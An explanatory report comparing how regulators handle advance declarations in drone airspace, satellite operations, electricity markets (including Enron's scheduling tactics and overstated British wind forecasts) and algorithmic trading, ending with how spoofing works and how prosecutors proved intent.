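The US is close to adopting rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA published a proposal in August 2025 and faces a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations had been considering the final rule since 10 July, and that the FAA had not issued it by 3 December. Until the rule takes effect, operators need individual permission for these flights, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026) by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

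The FAA explained in a January 2026 notice that the proposal covers both drones and the services that check their plans. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that companies would need certification before they could check for potential collisions and make sure drones follow their plans. Under an existing approval process, the FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires such services to submit a report from an accepted test system.

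Operators could also provide these services for themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. A delivery company could then avoid sharing its plans with an outside supplier before it has to. But it would also decide how much airspace to reserve, supply the position data and judge whether its own drones had kept to the plan. Certification can test whether the company's software works, but a regulator would still need access to the records to find out whether the company used it honestly.

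A drone operator can declare its route accurately and still meet a small aeroplane whose pilot never saw the declaration. In some circumstances, the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January 2026, and GAO found gaps in the FAA's plans for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

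The European Union's equivalent is U-space, and its main regulation has applied since January 2023. In airspace that a member state designates as U-space, an operator must get authorisation from a certified service provider before each flight. Providers process requests of equal priority in the order they receive them.

### Filing early and reserving too much

First-come priority rewards an operator for filing early, even if its plans are accurate. Evans and colleagues simulated two companies delivering parcels in the same area from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. One filed its flights up to 30 minutes ahead, while the other filed each flight when it was ready to leave. If two flights conflicted, the one filed later had to wait on the ground.

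When both companies filed at departure time, they had similar delays. When each had 250 delivery requests an hour and only one filed 30 minutes ahead, its flights waited just over half an hour on average, while its competitor's waited more than an hour and three-quarters. At 25 requests an hour, the same head start made a difference of no more than nine seconds. The simulated drones could avoid a conflict only by leaving later, so real operators that could change their routes would probably have shorter delays. But each drone reserved only its exact path, and reserving larger blocks would have caused more conflicts.

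The result was similar for air taxis. When two companies with equally high demand shared seven landing sites, the one that filed half an hour ahead had an average delay of about a minute, while its competitor's was over 20 minutes.

A regulator that measured this unfairness with a simple ratio could correct the wrong market. Evans and colleagues divided the geometric mean of the companies' delay costs by the arithmetic mean, so that equal costs score 1 and very unequal costs score close to zero. If costs are proportional to delays, the busy parcel market scores 0.85 and the quiet one scores 0.35. The quiet market scores much worse even though the gap between its companies' delays was a few seconds, compared with more than an hour in the busy market, because its early filer had almost no delay. The researchers therefore counted long delays more heavily, which brought the busy market's score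 below 0.6.

A company that takes orders days ahead loses nothing by filing early, but one that delivers hot meals would have to file before customers order. It might reserve 40 flights for Friday evening and cancel 25 when the orders don't come. Because it can cancel for free, it gets the option value described in section 3, while its competitors plan their routes around 25 flights that never take place.

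An operator can also reserve too much airspace for a real flight. A drone covering 6 kilometres at 20 metres a second takes five minutes. If its operator files six one-kilometre blocks, each lasting the 50 seconds the drone needs plus 10 seconds on either side, each kilometre is unavailable to others for 70 seconds. If the operator files the whole route as a single block with the same margins, every kilometre is unavailable for 320 seconds, more than four times as long. The drone is also less likely to leave the larger block, so reserving too much airspace gives the operator a better conformance record.

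*Evaluating Fairness in UTM Architecture and Operations* (Sachs, Evans and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the aircraft maker Airbus, gives two further reasons to exaggerate. Large reservations can keep competitors out, and negotiating over the resulting conflicts may reveal information about their operations. Smaller blocks leave the operator with fewer conflicts to resolve, but this is only a small advantage when the operator has filed first, because the others have to move.

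The ASTM standard says that blocks should be no larger than safety requires, and warns that larger ones could make the airspace less efficient. It limits the total number of corners in a plan to keep the calculations manageable, but this doesn't prevent hoarding, because one enormous rectangle has fewer corners than a narrow route that winds between buildings. The standard sets no requirements for fair access, although it requires services to log information that could help in writing such requirements later.

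Sachs and colleagues discuss basing the size of each block on how accurately the drone can navigate and communicate, so that the operator can't simply choose it. This would work well for a drone with tested equipment on a fixed route, but would be harder to apply to a search drone that might need to go anywhere in a valley.

Sachs and colleagues also discuss a European proposal to remove most of the advantage of filing early. All ordinary flights would have equal priority until a cut-off shortly before take-off, after which a plan would be protected from nearly all changes. If the cut-off were ten minutes, a company that filed at noon for a two o'clock flight would have no better claim than one that filed at quarter to two, and it would have to wait until ten to two to be sure of its route. A short cut-off therefore helps on-demand operators but somewhat disadvantages those that need certainty,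 and Sachs and colleagues say the effects need careful study.

An authority could deal with unused reservations by requiring each one to belong to a particular flight and checking that the flight took place. Airports already require airlines to make minimum use of the slots they hold from season to season, but an airline can meet the minimum by flying nearly empty aircraft. A modest charge for reserved airspace, which the operator pays whether or not it flies, would discourage speculative filing without giving the operator a reason to fly an empty drone. The charge would be hardest on emergency services that need large areas at short notice, so they would probably need an exemption.

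### Satellites that change course by themselves

Satellite operators share predictions of where their satellites will be over the next few days, including planned manoeuvres. Many send these to the US military, which compares them with its catalogue of tracked objects and warns of close approaches. The planned manoeuvres matter because a satellite in low orbit that speeds up or slows down by one centimetre a second will be about 2.6 kilometres from its predicted position a day later.

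SpaceX shares the predicted paths of its Starlink satellites, which can maneuver to avoid a collision without waiting for a person. When a satellite plans a maneuver, its last shared path becomes wrong, and other operators may rely on that path until they receive the new one. If another satellite responds to the same warning, the two could move into each other's way, like the drones in section 3 that both kept switching altitude. NASA and SpaceX dealt with this in a 2021 agreement under which Starlink satellites move and NASA's stay on course.

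China had no such agreement with SpaceX. In December 2021 it told the United Nations that its space station, with astronauts on board, had twice moved that year to avoid Starlink satellites. In the October encounter, the satellite had been manoeuvring continuously, and the Chinese operators said they couldn't reliably estimate its position because they didn't know its strategy. The satellite may have been making a routine change of orbit rather than an automatic avoidance manoeuvre, but an operator that doesn't know the plan would have the same difficulty predicting either.

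The United States replied that it had found no significant probability of a collision and so had not sent an emergency warning. Both governments could have been right, because the risk looks larger to an operator that has to allow for every path the other satellite might take.

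## What happens when a false schedule earns money?

In some electricity markets, a company can earn money from a false declaration because the operator pays for a planned action before anyone can see whether the company takes it. The energy trader Enron exploited such payments in California, and in Great Britain dozens of wind farms have declared more output than they produced.

### Why a grid operator needs schedules

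Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and each power line has a limited capacity. Some power stations take hours to start, so the grid operator needs companies to submit schedules in advance showing how much electricity they plan to produce, use, import and export. The operator checks the schedules for shortages and overloaded lines.

Actual amounts always differ from the schedules. The operator pays some stations to produce more or less in real time, then charges or pays each company for its difference at the real-time price. If a company schedules 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and delivers 90 when the real-time price is $80 per MWh, it pays $800 for the missing ten. These charges can lead a company to declare something other than its average output, as the wind farm in section 3 did, but they at least depend on metered output.

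The operator also pays companies to change their schedules. If companies plan to send too much power along a line, the operator can pay one of them to schedule power in the opposite direction (a counterflow) or pay a station to produce less. These payments are easier to exploit because they can depend on the schedule itself.

### Load that did not exist

During the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ran most of the state's grid. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) examined tactics that Enron's internal memos described.

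Enron's traders called one false-scheduling strategy "Fat Boy". Each company had to schedule equal amounts of supply and customer demand, or load. A power station inside California could produce more than it had scheduled, but an importer had to schedule its power in advance. If Enron wanted to import 1,000 MW for an hour and its customers needed only 500 MW, it could falsely declare 1,000 MW of load. When the customers used 500 MW, California's grid operator, CAISO, bought the other 500 MWh at the real-time price. At $200 per MWh, Enron received $100,000 for the surplus.

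During 2000, Enron routinely declared 500 to 1,000 MW of load that did not exist, making its declared load roughly twice its customers' actual demand. It could have offered the extra power openly in the real-time market, but CAISO suggests that Enron preferred the false load because it guaranteed a sale and let Enron reserve space on the transmission lines in advance.

Enron's false load did not cause the power emergencies, although a witness told a California Senate committee that it could have. CAISO declared emergencies based on the load and generation it observed in real time, and the power Enron scheduled against its false load arrived. The state's big utilities were declaring too little load, so Enron's false declaration made the total more accurate. If the utilities declared 1,000 MW too little and Enron 500 MW too much, CAISO had to find 500 MW at short notice instead of 1,000. The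 same tactic could have endangered the grid at a time of surplus, however.

Enron would also have earned less for its surplus power if the utilities had declared their load honestly, because the real-time price would have been lower. In September 2000, CAISO changed its settlement rules so that it could pay less for power it had not requested. The lower price applied only when CAISO was telling other suppliers to cut back, which was rare, and Enron kept filing false schedules until late November. It started again in August 2001, although other companies were by then declaring much more of their load.

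CAISO was considering letting companies declare load labelled as "virtual". They could then still trade on the difference between the advance and real-time prices without submitting false schedules, and CAISO could plan for the real load.

Enron could also make money indirectly by declaring false load. It owned 62 percent of the rights to collect congestion charges on southbound power along Path 26, which connects northern and southern California. If it declared extra load in the south, more power appeared to be heading that way and the charges could rise. CAISO estimated that this added between $1.3 million and $3.2 million to the roughly $34 million Enron collected, and considered these figures at the high end.

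### Exports that Enron cancelled

Suppose a line into California can carry 1,000 MW and companies have scheduled 1,100 MW of imports. Enron schedules a 100 MW export along the same line, which brings the net flow down to 1,000 MW. If CAISO pays $30 per MWh for the counterflow, Enron earns $3,000 for the hour. Enron cancels the export after the last advance market closes and keeps the $3,000. CAISO again has 1,100 MW scheduled on a line that can carry 1,000 MW, with less time to fix it.

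Enron earned $54,000 this way on three days between 14 June and 20 July 2000. CAISO banned the practice on 21 July and found no later cases. The ban worked quickly, probably because CAISO could see at once when a company had cancelled an export. CAISO was less certain about what companies had intended. Duke, another power company, earned $33,500 in two hours in May 2000 from exports that did not take place, but CAISO may have cut those exports itself.

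CAISO was also considering taking back congestion payments from a company if its actual load or generation differed from the schedule that earned the payments. CAISO would then not have to prove that the company had planned to cancel.

The memos described a cruder version in which a trader scheduled power over a line that was out of service. CAISO's software could not reject the schedule, so the trader hoped to collect a counterflow payment even though CAISO would have to stop the power.

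### Power that went in a circle

The tactic Enron called "Death Star" was harder to detect. Suppose the lines through California are full of power going north. A trader schedules 100 MW from Oregon south through California to Arizona, and then back to Oregon on lines outside CAISO's control. If CAISO pays $20 per MWh for the southbound counterflow and the return trip costs $5, the trader makes $1,500 an hour, even though no one has produced or used any power for this schedule.

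CAISO looked for cases where a company had earned counterflow payments on an import and an export of equal size. Enron collected $2,797,548 from such pairs between 1998 and 2001, but only $484,000 of this came from the routes between the Northwest and Southwest that the memos described. Other companies earned about $11.7 million from matching pairs, and one of them, Coral Power, earned more than Enron.

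These figures do not measure fraud, because a company that really bought power in Oregon and sold it in Arizona would also have a matching import and export. A trader could also avoid the search by splitting one side of the circle into two schedules. CAISO checked a sample against the electronic tags that should have shown where the power came from and where it went. In many cases, perhaps most, the tag was missing or had too little information to show whether the schedule was real.

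On paper, circular schedules could reduce congestion charges by using spare lines outside California. But CAISO's software assumed that power followed the scheduled route, and electricity often takes a different one, so the actual load on the congested line might not fall. If an operator cut the import half of a circular schedule in an emergency, the export half would lose its supply.

### Selling reserves and buying them back

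CAISO also paid companies to keep spare capacity on standby. Suppose a company sells 100 MW of this reserve a day ahead at $50 per MW, then buys it back an hour ahead at $20. It makes $3,000 and no longer has to keep that capacity on standby.

A company that sold reserve capacity and bought it back at a lower price may have owned the capacity and expected the price to fall, which is ordinary trading. Or it may have had no spare capacity and always meant to buy the reserve back, which made its declaration false. CAISO could not tell how often declarations were false, because a company that bought the reserve back never had to deliver it. Companies made about $60 million from the price difference through May 2002, including about $5 million for Enron.

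CAISO planned to make companies pay at least the day-ahead price when they bought reserves back. In the example, the company would pay $50 and make nothing. Like the $8 withdrawal fee in section 3, this rule removes the profit from dropping a declaration, and no one has to establish why the company dropped it.

### Paying British wind farms to stop

In Great Britain, each large generator tells the National Energy System Operator (NESO) how much power it expects to produce in every half-hour. The last version of this forecast, due an hour before the half-hour starts, is called the final physical notification. Windy parts of Scotland often produce more power than the lines can carry, so NESO pays wind farms there to reduce their output (curtailment). Generators set their own price for reducing output, and Ofgem (2024), the energy regulator, notes that they can still sell power as if they were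 generating it.

NESO calculates the payment from the declared output. Suppose a farm can produce 80 MWh in the next hour but declares 100. The lines have room for 50, so NESO tells the farm to produce 50 and pays £60 for each MWh of the reduction. The farm receives £3,000 for a reduction of 50 MWh, although it has reduced its output by only 30 and should have received £1,800.

The meter shows 50 MWh in both cases. NESO can't observe what the farm would have produced, because it instructed the farm not to produce it. When Enron cancelled its exports, CAISO could see afterwards that the power had not moved. But the farm's payment depends on output that was never produced, and the only figure for that output comes from the company being paid.

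Bloomberg examined 30 million market records from 2018 to June 2023 for signs that wind farms were exaggerating their forecasts. It compared each farm's forecasts with its actual output when the farm was not curtailed. According to Energy Voice, which carried the story, 40 of the 121 farms overstated their output by an average of 10 percent or more, and 27 of those by at least 20 percent.

Bloomberg estimated that consumers had overpaid those 40 farms by £51 million since 2018, assuming the farms exaggerated as much when curtailed as at other times. The true figure could be higher, since a farm that wanted a larger payment would exaggerate most when it expected to be curtailed. It could also be lower if the worst forecasts were for days when the lines had spare capacity. A forecast can be 20 percent too high by accident, but an operator trying to be accurate should have noticed and corrected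 an error that lasted five and a half years. Traders, academics and other market experts told Bloomberg that some operators exaggerated their forecasts.

Ofgem opened an investigation on the day an energy minister condemned the practice. It told City A.M. that it would take enforcement action if it found "egregious action or market abuse". It does not appear to have published any finding on the forecasts since.

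Ofgem obtained large payments from two of the farms in Bloomberg's analysis, but for charging excessive prices to reduce their output, not for their forecasts. Dorenell paid £5.53 million and Beatrice paid £33.14 million. Bloomberg had found that Dorenell's forecasts were about 26 percent too high and that Beatrice's were 6 to 10 percent too high for part of the period, according to its article *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules*.

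Excessive prices are easier to prove than false forecasts. To prove that a forecast was false, Ofgem would need to know what the operator expected at the time. Beatrice's prices were on record, and Ofgem could compare them with the costs and benefits of reducing output. It found that the prices did not properly reflect payments Beatrice avoided under its subsidy contract. Beatrice said the breach was unintentional but still had to pay.

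### How accurate a declaration has to be

Britain's technical rules for generators, the Grid Code, already required each declaration to be the company's "best estimate" of its output. This requirement concerns what the company believes, and a company can usually find some forecast to support a high number. NESO has since set numerical limits, beginning with wind farms. Its *Guidance Note* (2026), published in September, extends them to nearly all the generators and other units that submit declarations.

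Each month, NESO measures the net and absolute errors in a farm's declarations. If a farm declares 10 MWh too much in one hour and 10 MWh too little in the next, its net error is zero and its absolute error is 20 MWh. The net error shows whether the farm tends to declare too much or too little, which affects its payments, and the absolute error shows how far NESO can rely on each declaration.

| Type of unit | Limit on net error | Limit on absolute error |
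|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and tidal | 3% of available capacity, in either direction | 9.4% of available capacity |
| Gas, batteries and most others | 1% of available capacity, in either direction | 2.6% of available capacity |

The 3 percent limit allows errors larger than 3 percent of a wind farm's output, because it is a share of capacity and wind farms usually produce far less than their capacity. A 100 MW farm could produce at most 72,000 MWh in a 30-day month, so its net error may reach 2,160 MWh. If it produces 21,600 MWh, it can overstate its output by 10 percent, Bloomberg's threshold for counting a farm as overstating, and still pass. NESO also tells operators to avoid forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, but it mainly considers this when a unit has already missed the limits.

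Wind farms' declarations have become more accurate. The June 2026 draft of NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026) reports that their average net error fell from 6.95 percent of capacity in 2023 to 5.03 percent in 2024 and 3.36 percent in 2025. The number of units that typically met the net limit rose from 107 to 162. Formal monitoring began only in March 2025, so it can't explain the first year's improvement. Bad publicity, Ofgem's investigation and NESO's first guidance in August 2024 may all have contributed. NESO also publishes each unit's errors every month, so companies can compare themselves with their competitors.

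Large errors outside the wind industry often look more like carelessness than deceit. NESO found batteries whose meters recorded power flowing in the opposite direction from the one declared, and small groups of generators that produced power without declaring any. A numerical limit works for these cases because NESO can apply it without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead it.

NESO enforces the limits slowly. After three months of poor results it may warn the company, and after six it will consider reporting the company to Ofgem. It doesn't closely examine a single bad month, and it leaves out months affected by exceptional circumstances. New wind farms are exempt for a year because their forecasting models need data. Companies asked which other excuses would count, but NESO's *FPN Good Industry Practice* (2025) gives no full list because sites differ too much. This is fair to a farm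 with an unusual problem, but it also gives a company many ways to dispute its results and delay a report.

### The hours the test leaves out

The September version excludes every half-hour in which NESO pays a unit to change its output, because NESO wants to measure accuracy under normal conditions. But those are the half-hours in which a false declaration earns money. The 2025 version included them and adjusted the expected output to match NESO's instruction. This could detect a farm that ignored an instruction, but a farm that declared 100 MWh, was told to produce 50 and produced 50 would have shown no error, even if it could not have produced 100.

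NESO judges whether a farm exaggerates by checking its forecasts for hours when it isn't curtailed. Suppose a 100 MW farm overstates its forecast by 20 MWh an hour in the 90 hours of a month when it expects to be curtailed, and makes unbiased forecasts the rest of the time. If it is curtailed in 60 of those hours, it collects £72,000 in extra compensation at £60 per MWh. Its overstatement in the other 30 hours totals 600 MWh, well within the monthly limit of 1,980 MWh that applies once NESO excludes the 60 curtailed hours.

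Before the September change, NESO compared results with and without curtailed periods and found little difference. It also compared a heavily curtailed wind farm with its less curtailed extension, using declarations prepared by the same company. The net error was only slightly higher at the heavily curtailed site. This is some evidence that the adjustment did not matter much for the test, but NESO could not tell what a curtailed farm would have produced by comparing its metered output with NESO's instructions.

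### Making a false declaration less profitable

Britain has also begun to require declarations for access to another market. NESO pays batteries and other fast-acting units to help keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz. Under Ofgem's *Decision to approve Dynamic Response Services proposed amendments* (2026), a unit that has switched off its final declarations counts as unavailable for these services from 31 July 2026. ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* explains that this applies even if the unit could have responded.

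The loss of access is automatic, so NESO doesn't need a six-month investigation. But the rule only covers whether a unit submits declarations, so a battery whose declarations are inaccurate remains eligible. NESO had also proposed a four-step scale of penalties for units that perform poorly in these markets. Ofgem rejected it because NESO had not consulted the industry enough, though NESO may propose it again.

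Another NESO proposal would require each unit's declarations to match its sales, according to Cornwall Insight's *Comment on NESO's reformed national pricing proposal*. At present, a wind farm can sell 80 MWh, declare 100 to NESO and produce 80 without paying for a shortfall, because Britain compares output with sales when it settles differences. Under the proposal, a farm that declared 100 would also have to sell 100, so it would have to buy the missing 20 whenever NESO did not curtail it.

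That cost might still be too small. The farm that guesses right two times out of three gains £60 in compensation per false MWh when it is right, so it would have to lose more than £120 per false MWh when it is wrong to make false schedules unprofitable. A farm that predicts curtailment better would have to lose even more.

NESO could instead base the payment on better evidence of what the farm would have produced. Wind farms already have to send it a signal called Power Available, which estimates how much they could generate in the current wind. In the 2025 consultation, a respondent suggested monitoring this signal and using it to judge the declarations. NESO declined, noting that the Grid Code already has separate accuracy requirements for Power Available.

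If payments were based on Power Available, a high forecast would no longer raise them. The signal comes from the farm's own equipment, so a dishonest operator could try to inflate it too. But NESO could compare it with the farm's metered output until it told the farm to turn down, and with readings from neighbouring farms after that. An estimate that jumped from 80 to 100 MW just as curtailment began, while the wind at neighbouring farms stayed the same, would be hard to explain.

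## What do algorithmic trading rules make firms declare?

Regulators of the fastest automated markets mostly require firms to declare the trading algorithms that decide when to buy or sell and at what price, but rarely each trade. The European Union, China and India all have versions of this rule. The United States considered but dropped a stricter version that would have given its futures regulator access to firms' source code.

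Nobody could review a separate declaration for every trade. China classes an account as high-frequency if it places or cancels 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day, and even the daily threshold averages more than one a second over the four hours that its stock exchanges are open. Trading algorithms also respond to prices that nobody knew a minute earlier, so a declaration would often be wrong by the time of the trade. If it were accurate and public, other traders could front-run the trade. The algorithm itself may run for weeks without a major change, which gives a supervisor time to ask questions about it.

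### What European firms file

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its home regulator and the regulator of each trading venue where it is a member. The notification only has to state that the firm does this kind of trading. The home regulator may then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, controls and tests, either once or regularly. High-frequency firms must also keep a chronological record of every order they place or cancel.

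Firms do most of the checking themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially updating it, and someone senior management has chosen must authorise the launch. The firm also sets limits in advance on the price, value and number of orders, the size of its positions, and how many instruments and venues the algorithm may trade. The firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

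When a firm materially changes its trading software, it records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A new strategy therefore needs approval inside the firm, but these rules don't require the firm to tell the regulator before trading on it.

A separate record-keeping rule lets the regulator trace orders back to the algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires a trading venue to record which person or algorithm decided on each order and which one carried it out. An algorithm gets a code of up to 50 characters. If a regulator sees suspicious orders with the same code, it can ask the firm for that algorithm's description and test results. The code works like the licence plate in section 1, and it also lets the regulator compare the firm's description with what the algorithm did.

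Market makers, which earn money by continuously offering both to buy and to sell, have a stricter duty. A firm that does this by algorithm must sign a binding agreement with the venue to keep quoting for a set proportion of trading hours. This is a commitment in the sense of section 1. The firm may stop quoting in exceptional circumstances, such as extreme volatility, although that is when other traders most need someone to trade with.

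Regulators have had trouble deciding what counts as one strategy. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, addressed this in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). ESMA warns that some firms may describe their trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. A supervisor learns little from either. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and must result in trading behaviour a supervisor can observe.

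A limit on single orders has the same loophole as the refund limit in section 2, because trading algorithms routinely split large orders into small ones. If a firm's limit is 10,000 shares and its algorithm splits an order for 50,000 into ten orders of 5,000, each small order is within the limit. ESMA therefore expects the firm to check the original order and the running total as well. However, firms choose their own limits, and a high limit would let most mistakes through.

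### Retraining a model

An algorithm that learns from data can change its behaviour without anyone editing its rules. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

A firm that retrains its model every night needs about 250 approvals a year if it treats each retraining as a material change, and whoever signs them will probably stop reading them carefully. If it treats each one as minor, the model in December may trade very differently from the one it tested in January. The firm could instead set a tolerance for changes to the algorithm itself, by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one on the same set of past market days and repeating the full tests once the two versions' orders differ by more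 than a set amount.

ESMA says firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It bases this on an existing rule that requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. A general understanding may be enough to explain what a model responds to, but not why it cancelled a particular order. AI trading isn't currently on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the logging duty in Article 12 doesn't apply to it.

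European regulators have otherwise left the declarations unchanged. ESMA consulted on changes to the order records, but in June 2025 its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) proposed none, because ESMA wanted to review all the overlapping reporting rules together.

### China's "report first, trade later" rule

Program trading accounts for more than a quarter of the trading volume in mainland China's main share market, according to Ge (2024), a lawyer at Han Kun. Since October 2024, an investor has had to file a report before starting it. A translation of the rule by Conventus Law (2024) lists what the report must contain:

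- the account, its funds and any borrowed money
- the type and main content of the trading strategy, and how the program carries out trades
- the highest number of orders and cancellations per second and per day
- the name, version and developer of the software

A broker's client reports to the broker and may not start algorithmic trading until the broker has checked and confirmed the information. The broker then passes the report to the stock exchange. High-frequency traders must also report where their servers are, how their systems performed in tests and what they will do if the systems fail. China extended similar duties to futures trading in October 2025.

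The rule requires investors to file a report for approval, but the broker only confirms that the report is correct and doesn't have to judge whether the strategy is good for the market. The rule's most unusual feature is that the exchanges must then regularly compare each investor's trading with the strategy and frequency it reported. They may inspect investors whose trading often doesn't match.

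The check works much better for frequency than for strategy. If an investor reports a maximum of 200 orders a second and sends 290, the exchange can see the breach in its own records. But if the investor describes its strategy as "buying undervalued shares and selling overvalued ones", almost any trading would fit. The reported maximum can also change how the investor trades. Investors that reach 300 orders a second have more to report and may face higher fees, so some will probably cap their programs at 299, which would help exchanges that are worried about overloaded systems.

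The duty to report in advance is also weaker for changes than for new programs. Chambers, a legal publisher, summarizes the rules that took effect in January 2026 for investors who trade mainland Chinese shares through Hong Kong. A change in the main type of strategy counts as material, but a broker's client has until the fifth trading day of the following month to report it. If a client changes strategy on 2 March, its broker may not hear until early April and then has five more trading days to pass the report on, while the client can use the new strategy throughout.

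Changes in account size have a separate reporting threshold. A firm whose account grows from 2 million to 20 million yuan must report the change, because the account has grown by more than five times and by more than 10 million yuan. A firm whose account grows from 100 million to 400 million yuan does not have to, although the extra 300 million could move prices much more.

A broker must refuse program trades from an investor that ignores reminders to report. This is easier to enforce than a fine, but it mainly deters investors from failing to report, since a broker may not notice a misleading description. In June 2026, the chairman of China's securities regulator promised to refine the program trading rules and prevent the abuse of technological advantages, according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions* (2026).

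### India's registered algorithms

India has extended registration to algorithms used by ordinary investors, many of whom buy them from outside companies. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), from India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires a broker to get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers. Every order from that algorithm carries an identifier issued by the exchange.

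SEBI calls an algorithm a "white box" if users can see and reproduce its logic, and a "black box" if they can't. The provider of a black box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. If the provider changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again, which is a stricter rule on changes than China's.

The distinction is useful for AI agents because it lets a provider keep its method secret, though the provider then takes on extra duties and becomes easier to hold responsible. But a learned model might count as a black box even if the provider published everything, since a user could read millions of numerical weights and still not know what the model would do.

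SEBI delayed the start several times after brokers and software vendors asked for more time, and the full framework has applied since 1 April 2026. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the National Stock Exchange tightened its rules on the fixed internet addresses from which retail investors' algorithms connect. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reported the same month that SEBI was preparing guidelines on AI, and that experts were worried about who pays when automated advice goes wrong.

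### The American demand for source code

Two accidents persuaded the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to consider rules for automated trading. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US markets plunged and recovered within minutes. In August 2012, a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. The CFTC asked the industry more than 120 questions in 2013 and proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015.

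The proposal included risk controls and testing, and it would have made some trading firms register with the CFTC for the first time. The most disputed part would have required firms to keep their source code and hand it over when the agency asked. The agency would not have needed a subpoena, which is a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

Trading firms objected that source code was among their most valuable secrets. A competitor who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it, and hackers might steal the government's copy or a departing employee might leak it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became its chairman, argued that a subpoena gives the code's owner due process before the government takes the code. *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the CFTC's revised plan, would have required the commissioners to approve a demand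 for code, but it still would not have required a subpoena.

Firms also complained that the rules were too prescriptive, that the controls could duplicate existing ones, and that the benefits didn't justify the cost, according to CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). The commissioners voted 3–2 in June 2020 to withdraw the proposal, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, a futures industry trade association.

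In its place, the CFTC proposed three general principles, which it adopted that December. They apply to exchanges, not directly to traders. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put electronic orders through risk controls before they trade, and promptly notify the CFTC after any significant disruption. Traders don't have to declare their algorithms to the agency in advance.

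The CFTC might have learned less from the source code than either side assumed. Code can show that a program cancels an order under certain conditions, but someone has to find those lines among perhaps millions. For a learned model, the code may only describe how to train and run the model, while the trading behaviour depends on the weights and the data. The CFTC could also still subpoena the code once it suspected a particular firm, so the proposal would mainly have made it easier to look at code before any suspicion arose.

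### An order is also a declaration

Traders do declare something about each trade, but only while an order is open. A trader who places an order on an exchange to buy 40 contracts at $80 declares a willingness to buy at that price, and is committed to it because anyone may accept the order while it is open. But the trader can usually cancel the order within milliseconds at no cost, whereas a Korean insider needs an accepted excuse to drop an announced sale.

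Other traders read these orders as evidence of where the price is going. If many more people seem to want to sell than to buy, the price will probably fall. A trader can exploit this by placing a large order it intends to cancel, which is called spoofing.

Suppose an oil contract covers 1,000 barrels. A spoofer wants to buy five contracts cheaply and sell them for slightly more.

| Step | What happens | Open orders to buy | Open orders to sell |
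|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The market before the spoofer arrives | 40 at $80.00 | 40 at $80.04 |
| 2 | The spoofer offers to buy 5 at $80.01 | 5 at $80.01, 40 at $80.00 | 40 at $80.04 |
| 3 | The spoofer offers to sell 200 at $80.04 | 5 at $80.01, 40 at $80.00 | 240 at $80.04 |
| 4 | Another trader, expecting the price to fall, sells 5 at $80.01 | 40 at $80.00 | 240 at $80.04 |
| 5 | The spoofer cancels the order to sell 200 | 40 at $80.00 | 40 at $80.04 |

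The spoofer then does the reverse. It offers to sell its five contracts at $80.03 and places an order to buy 200 at $80.00. Another trader expects the price to rise and buys the five contracts, and the spoofer then cancels the large order. It has gained two cents a barrel on 5,000 barrels, or $100. A program could repeat this many times a day.

The large orders carry some risk for the spoofer. In step 3, a buyer who wanted 240 contracts could have accepted every order at $80.04, and the spoofer would have sold $16 million of oil it never meant to sell. But 40 contracts from other traders are ahead of the spoofer's in the queue, so the spoofer usually has time to cancel.

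A fee on cancelled orders would make spoofing unprofitable without anyone having to prove a motive. A spoofer who cancels 400 contracts to earn $100 would lose the whole gain to a fee of 25 cents a contract. China's rule lets exchanges charge high-frequency traders for cancellations. But honest market makers also cancel constantly as prices move, and they would offer worse prices to cover the fee.

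### How prosecutors proved intent

US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. A 2010 statute prohibits placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", according to Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017). The first person convicted under it was Michael Coscia, founder of Panther Energy Trading.

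Coscia used a program that placed a small order on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large orders once the price had moved in favour of the small one. According to Law360 (2017), he argued that his orders were real, that many traders had traded at his prices, and that cancelling orders is commonplace. All of this could be true of a spoofer. In the example above, the other traders could have accepted any of the orders, and they did accept the small ones.

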